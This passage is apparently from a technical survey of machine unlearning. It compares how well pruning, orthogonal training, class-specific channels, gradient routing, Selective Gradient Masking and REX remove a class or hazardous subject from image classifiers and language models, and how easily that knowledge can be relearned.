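Researchers had noticed years earlier that convolutional networks recover well from pruning. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) asked whether the choice of filters matters when pruning a network to make it smaller. They took a VGG-16 that classified ImageNet pictures with 69.91% accuracy, removed filters at random one layer at a time, and fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training pictures. Its final accuracy was 65.0% with a quarter of the filters removed, 56.9% with half removed and 41.5% with three quarters removed.

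On this network, only one of the six scoring rules tested did better than random choice at all three levels. That rule keeps the filters with the largest weights, and its advantage almost disappeared after fine-tuning on all the training images. When fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, nearly all the networks reached their best accuracy after about two passes.

Unlike Lo and colleagues, they deleted the filters instead of masking them, so there were no masked weights to restore. But they fine-tuned on pictures of all 1,000 classes, and the pruning didn't target any one class. The network was recovering classes it had only partly lost, which is easier than relearning a class that was deliberately removed.

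In a side experiment, retraining all the layers after pruning brought accuracy to 67%. Retraining only the convolutional layers brought it to 66.23%, but retraining only the fully connected layers at the end brought it to just 8%, because the surviving filters were producing features too distorted for those layers to use. A last-layer relearning test run straight after pruning could therefore give a low score for a class that would be relearned easily once the other layers had adjusted. It is safer to run such a test after fine-tuning, and then to run one that retrains the whole network.

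They also trained a VGG-16 from random weights with half the usual number of filters. It reached 61.90%, well below the pruned network of the same shape, so the surviving weights seem to have given the pruned network an advantage. Liu and colleagues later found that narrow networks can catch up if they train for long enough. The surviving weights may therefore mainly speed up training, and a relearning test with a small budget would measure that speed.

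### The nearest thing to a relearning test on images

Mittal and colleagues also pruned networks to keep only a subset of classes. They selected 52 ImageNet classes, such as breeds of dog, that correspond to the 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC, an object-detection dataset. They then pruned the network and fine-tuned it only on those 52. With half the filters removed, random pruning gave 82.0% accuracy on the 52 classes, while keeping the filters with the largest gradients on those classes gave 79.5%. Choosing filters by their relevance to particular classes thus brought no benefit after fine-tuning, at least when the aim was to keep those classes.

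Next, they used the pruned networks as the starting point for an object detector, which locates objects in a picture as well as naming them. They compared a network prepared on the 52 relevant classes with one prepared on 52 unrelated classes, and trained both detectors on the Pascal VOC pictures. The detector built on an unpruned network scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Filters removed at random | Prepared on unrelated classes | Prepared on relevant classes | Prepared on all 1,000 classes |
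|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.650 | 0.647 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.602 |
| 75% | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0.505 |

The network prepared on unrelated classes did as well as the one prepared on relevant classes. So a network that has lost a quarter of its filters and was last trained on other classes can still learn to detect dogs and cars, given enough labelled pictures.

It isn't clear whether the network prepared on unrelated classes had ever been trained on the relevant ones. Mittal and colleagues describe it as trained on the 52 unrelated classes, but they made other pruned networks in the paper from one trained on all 1,000. If they made this one from that network too, it could have kept some knowledge of dogs and cars. If not, the result shows how well general features transfer to new classes. Either way, the detector trained on thousands of labelled objects and the filters had been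 removed at random, so the experiment can't show whether deleting a class's own channels makes the class slower to relearn.

### Which claims of irreversibility the evidence reaches

A pruned network can almost certainly learn the class again if it has plenty of data. Mittal and colleagues' networks learned to detect objects after losing up to half their filters, with only a moderate loss of accuracy. Lo and colleagues' models regained a concept after a similar cut, although their pruned neurons may not have stayed off. A classifier that had lost only 5% of its channels would very likely be able to relearn trucks from 5,000 pictures. Cai and colleagues found that even networks that have never seen a class have features that help to recognise it.

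Nobody has tested whether the class stays removed after a small update to the pruned network, the question that matters most to someone who fears misuse. Running Dehghani and colleagues' test on a pruned classifier would take little computing time, so the computation required doesn't explain why nobody has done it.

A pruned and fine-tuned network might resist relearning about as well as a fully retrained one, because TF-IDF pruning ends with long fine-tuning on the retained classes, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments fine-tuning alone resisted relearning about as well as full retraining did. But that resistance could come entirely from the fine-tuning, and on a small budget the remaining channels could still give the network a head start in relearning the class.

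Finding out what the deletion adds would require running the same relearning test on three fine-tuned copies of the classifier: one missing its truck channels, one missing as many randomly chosen channels, and one with all its channels. If the first copy relearned trucks more slowly than the other two but learned an unrelated new class just as fast, that would be the first direct evidence that deleting a class's channels makes the class harder to relearn.

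The retraining experiments don't show whether someone can calculate the deleted weights from the released file. The argument that no one can is mathematical, and Zhang and colleagues showed in their work on image generators that it is weaker for masked weights.

The experiments also don't establish whether an operator can undo the removal without a saved copy of the original model. Lo and colleagues' models regained their performance partly by using different neurons, so retraining produced a substitute rather than restoring the original. This is compatible with Konduru's definition of structural irreversibility, which allows the original behaviour to return through retraining.

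## Training a network so that one part can be removed cleanly

Deleting the truck channels from an ordinary network harms other classes and leaves some knowledge of trucks behind, because the classes share weights. If training confined a class or subject to known units, deleting those units should remove more of it and do less damage to the rest.

In image classifiers, researchers have tried to make the filters in a layer less alike or to assign channels to classes in advance. In language models, researchers have controlled which weights each piece of text can change.

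### Filters that overlap less

Gong and colleagues, who compared TF-IDF pruning with faster methods, also proposed a method of their own. It starts with a penalty during training that discourages similar filters. Each filter in a layer becomes one long row of weights, and the rows together form a matrix W. The penalty is

L_ortho = ‖WWᵀ − I‖,

where I is the identity matrix and the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Training minimises the usual classification error plus a multiple of this penalty. An off-diagonal entry of WWᵀ is zero when two filters are at right angles, or orthogonal. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one filter, which the penalty pushes towards 1. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1 but overlap by 0.8, so the penalty is √(2 × 0.8²), or about 1.13. Replacing the second filter with (0, 1) would reduce it to zero.

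The penalty discourages two filters from detecting the same pattern, but it doesn't refer to classes, so a single filter can still detect wheels on both trucks and cars. Some layers also can't satisfy the penalty fully. In a first layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights each, for example, at most 27 filters can be at right angles to each other.

To find the truck channels, Gong and colleagues take each channel's strongest response anywhere in a picture, average it over truck pictures and subtract the same average for the other classes. Unlike the averages in TF-IDF pruning, this score doesn't penalize channels that respond to small parts of a truck. The method needs only about one to five pictures, a single run through the network and no gradients.

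They tested the penalty by removing the same share of filters from two versions of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Filters weakened in each layer | Forget, orthogonal | Forget, ordinary | Retained, orthogonal | Retained, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.70% | 92.40% | 93.81% | 92.29% |
| 2% | 42.00% | 84.35% | 92.84% | 92.25% |
| 3% | 16.10% | 76.40% | 91.87% | 92.21% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 68.30% | 90.39% | 92.01% |
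| 5% | 0.0% | 43.30% | 90.34% | 89.60% |

At 5%, the orthogonal network recognised no examples of the class, while the ordinary one still recognised 43% of them and did slightly worse on the other classes. Neither network was fine-tuned afterwards, so the drop to 0% can't come from further training without the class. This is good evidence that the penalty makes a class easier to suppress, though the comparison covers only one class and one type of network.

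### Weakening filters instead of deleting them

The filters in that table stayed in the network. Gong and colleagues use soft pruning, which multiplies the weights of the k-th highest-scoring filter by 1 − S_k, where

S_k = max(λ, 1 − k/N).

N is the number of filters selected in the layer, and λ sets the minimum amount by which each must shrink. In a layer of 64 channels, 5% is 3.2, which rounds up to N = 4. With λ = 0.2, the four filters change as follows.

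| Rank | S_k | Share of the weights kept | Factor that restores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.25 |

Multiplying each filter by the factor in the last column restores the original network, apart from rounding error. The operator can do this easily if nobody has trained the network since. A stranger would have to work out which filters to restore and by how much, but the training penalty may make that easy too, because it pushes every filter towards length 1 and filters with lengths near 0.25 or 0.5 would stand out.

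Batch normalisation could undo the pruning without anyone intending it. If soft pruning keeps a share s of a filter's weights, the filter's output changes from c to s·c, its mean from μ to s·μ and its variance from σ² to s²·σ². Once the network has updated its stored mean and variance, the normalised output is

γ · (sc − sμ) / √(s²σ² + ε) + β ≈ γ · (c − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

which is almost the same as before pruning. In a ResNet, which normalises each filter's output, soft pruning therefore seems to work only as long as the stored values are out of date. Running unlabelled pictures through the network in training mode should bring back most of what it could do before, including recognising trucks. Gong and colleagues don't report such a test. They did fine-tune their pruned networks for three to five passes, after which forget accuracy was 0% for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. But that fine-tuning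 would suppress the truck output even if the truck filters had recovered.

Setting λ to 1 multiplies the selected filters by zero, so they can't be recovered from the file. In the orthogonal ResNet-18, this reduced retained accuracy to 66.47%, compared with 90.34% at λ = 0.4. Forget accuracy was 0% in both cases. The selected filters were evidently still important for other classes, although some of the loss may come from the outdated normalisation values. An operator who wants permanent removal could train with the penalty, delete the filters and then fine-tune. Fine-tuning should restore accuracy more easily from 66% than from the 21% that Wang and colleagues' much smaller ResNet retained after pruning.

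Soft pruning took 0.13 seconds on the ResNet-18. The optional fine-tuning took another 16 to 19 seconds and brought retained accuracy to between 92.4% and 95.3%, depending on the class. These times exclude the original training, which has to include the penalty from the start.

### The same idea in federated learning

*FedOrtho* (2026) extends orthogonal training and soft pruning to federated learning. It applies the penalty only to the deep layers, because applying it to shallow or middle layers did little to make the deep features less alike. The experiments simulated 100 devices, with 10 training in each of 1,000 rounds. Removing one CIFAR-100 class reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, whether the classes were spread evenly or unevenly across devices. Three other federated methods left it between 3.9% and 8.9%. FedOrtho's accuracy on the remaining classes was 48.91% with an even spread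 and 43.62% with the most uneven one, less than a percentage point below retraining in both cases.

The results with all the data on one computer are less useful as confirmation, because they don't seem to be independent of Gong and colleagues' results. Many of the figures for retraining and the other methods are identical in both, down to the hundredth of a second.

*FedOrtho* also gives a proof that orthogonal filters separate the classes, but one step looks wrong. In that step, a filter's strongest response over many independent patches of a picture is supposed to shrink towards zero as the number of patches grows, but adding more random values can't lower their expected maximum. For 100 independent values from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 2.5, while the formula in the proof gives roughly 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The support for orthogonal training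 therefore comes from the experiments, which don't include a relearning test.

### Giving each class its own channels

The earlier method *ERM-KTP* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a table G to the last convolutional layer, with one row per class and one column per channel. Each entry is between 0 and 1 and sets the share of that channel's output available for recognising that class. Training alternates between ordinary passes, which use all the channels, and masked passes, which multiply each picture's feature maps by the row of G for its class. In a masked pass, the network therefore has to recognise a truck using only the channels open to trucks.

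Two penalties shape the table while it trains. One limits the sum of its entries, and the other is the sum of

G_a · G_b over all pairs of classes a and b,

which is zero only if no two classes share a channel. In a 20-layer ResNet with 64 channels in its last layer, training reached this state, leaving about six channels for each class of CIFAR-10. Closing the channels of a class during a masked pass then reduced accuracy on it to 0% and left the other classes at 91.8%. The table made training 28% slower for this network and 6% slower for a much larger one on CIFAR-100.

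To remove the truck class, Lin and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the first one's final feature maps with the truck channels blanked out. They also zero the weights that connect those channels to the output, then delete the original network. The method is closer to distillation than to pruning. Removing one class lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 91.3% to 90.0%. Removing four classes took 124 seconds, compared with 668 for retraining, 492 for fine-tuning and 68 for random relabelling.

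*ERM-KTP* also reports a relearning test, which most papers on class removal omit. The test measures how many passes over the full training data each network needs to recover the forgotten classes. Networks that had forgotten through fine-tuning or random relabelling needed about 50 passes, while the *ERM-KTP* network and the retrained reference each needed about 100.

This suggests that separating the classes beforehand can bring a network close to one that never saw the forgotten classes. However, both networks could have recovered around pass 100 because of the learning rate. In the original training, it dropped to a tenth of its value after 100 passes, which often causes a sudden rise in accuracy, and the relearning runs may have used the same schedule. The test also used all the pictures of the forgotten classes.

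The separation applies only to the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers can still share features among all the classes, and new final channels could use those features. The method also needs at least as many channels in the last convolutional layer as there are classes. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 channels there, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet or for a face recognition system with thousands of people.

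### Gradient routing

Language models have no list of classes, so a method for them has to define the target by the text itself. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that specifies which parts of the network may learn from each piece of data. The network uses all its parts to make predictions, but when the training program works backwards to calculate the gradients, it multiplies some of them by zero. The parts that would have received those gradients don't learn from that example.

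They tested their three-step procedure for removing a subject on a small language model trained on children's stories. They targeted every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, which was about a fifth of the data.

1. Expand: add new neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole model from scratch. On selected words in the forest stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
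3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Deleting the neurons returns the model to its original size, as physical channel deletion would, but nobody has to search for the right neurons after training. Cloud and colleagues suspect that the pruned models of Lo and colleagues relearned so quickly because it is very hard to find exactly the parts of a trained network that perform a task.

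One could also leave the forest stories out of the training data. This filtering resisted relearning best when every forest story was correctly labelled. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal features for the unwanted text. Gradient routing did better than filtering when some forest stories were unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues explain this by "absorption". Once the new neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about forests. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of data they routed.

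In a larger test, removal became selective only after further training. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1.69 on virology and 1.94 on general text, so the immediate damage was greater on general text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text and some retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology and 0.03 on general text.

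Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress each picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstruct the picture from them, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every 0 to 4. However, a network trained on only one group of digits could still encode the other group well. Routing therefore left less usable information about 0 to 4 in the second half than never training on those digits would have. The layers that produce the 32 numbers stayed fixed in this test, and someone who retrained them might be able to recover the missing digits.

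### Biology in a model trained on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing that disturbed training less. The method calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update, so the other gradients stay correct. The earlier version blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which also changed the gradients of weights further back.

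They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the target. In each block of the model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, the parts that carry information between words. The training treated three groups of articles differently:

| Articles | Reserved units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Learn | Take part but don't learn |
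| A random tenth of the rest | Switched off | Learn |
| All remaining articles | Learn | Learn |

Switching off the reserved units for some articles trains the model to work without them. After training, Shilov and colleagues set all the weights of these units to zero. This is masking, but because every weight is zero, the units stay off during further training.

They then tried to teach the model biology again by training all its weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted the biology tokens (word fragments) it needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology. For comparison, they applied RMU to an ordinary model and trained two others on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

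| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

To relearn biology, the masked model needed seven times as much biology text as the model after RMU. It needed as much as a model that had never seen an article labelled biology or a neighbouring subject, which is the equivalent of the retrained reference used for image classifiers. The dataset's biology articles contain about 137 million tokens, and the masked model needed roughly two thirds of that amount.

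Shilov and colleagues checked whether general damage explained the slow relearning by repeating the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when they were as weak on general subjects as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the method had hidden part of the knowledge rather than removing it.

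Someone can still put biology text in the prompt, even if the model is slow to relearn biology. Shilov and colleagues expect their model to be as vulnerable to this as a model trained on filtered data. They measured only the loss, because a model this small can't do meaningfully well on tests of dangerous knowledge.

### What the separation costs

Shilov and colleagues express differences in performance as differences in training computation. On general subjects, the masked model's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model, by the equivalent of 10% and 15% more computation, because they used the training time saved on biology to learn other subjects.

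The loss of performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment was equivalent to losing 38% of the training compute, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. The model therefore lost much of what it would have learned about these subjects, along with its knowledge of biology.

Masking has a clearer advantage over filtering when the labels are poor. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after the removal it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000, or 0.7% as many. With filtering, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but current models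 are far larger.

Every picture in a dataset such as CIFAR-10 has a label, so this advantage would matter less for removing trucks. It could matter in a large collection where trucks also appear in the background of pictures with other labels.

### Choosing the target in advance

The main limit of gradient routing and Selective Gradient Masking is that the developer must choose the target before training. If someone asks to remove the truck class from a finished classifier, retraining it with routing would make little sense, because retraining it without trucks would take about the same compute. Routing is more useful to a developer who wants two versions of a model, one with the target and one without.

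A network trained this way may be weak on the removable subject even with its reserved units intact. Before Shilov and colleagues zeroed those units, their main model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Reserving more units and letting biology text update some shared weights reduced that figure to 30%, but also made the later removal somewhat less complete.

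The methods for image classifiers, orthogonal training and *ERM-KTP*, are more flexible because they try to separate every class, so no one has to predict which one will need to be removed. They still have to be part of the original training, so they can't help with a classifier that was already trained without them.

Two projects from 2026 try to loosen the limit for language models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put several kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off for different users. AE Studio, where most of them work, reports that one such model can approximate several models that were each trained without one category of data. The result held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the company calls the research preliminary. The developer still has to choose the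 categories before training, but can decide later which ones to remove.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present REX, a method for already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX copies the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies among the experts, while the model processes general text without them. Deleting the copies then removes much of the hazardous knowledge, and a light round of RMU reduces what remains.

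On a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3 points. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the biology test rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with the best of the other methods. The original model scored 83.2%, and guessing would give 25%.

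These figures are weaker evidence of permanence than they look. In the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer puts the removed experts back before this fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so that the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts and would train only what is left. The result shows that a developer can keep improving the model without bringing much of the knowledge back, but it doesn't show how much would return if someone trained the public version on hazardous biology.
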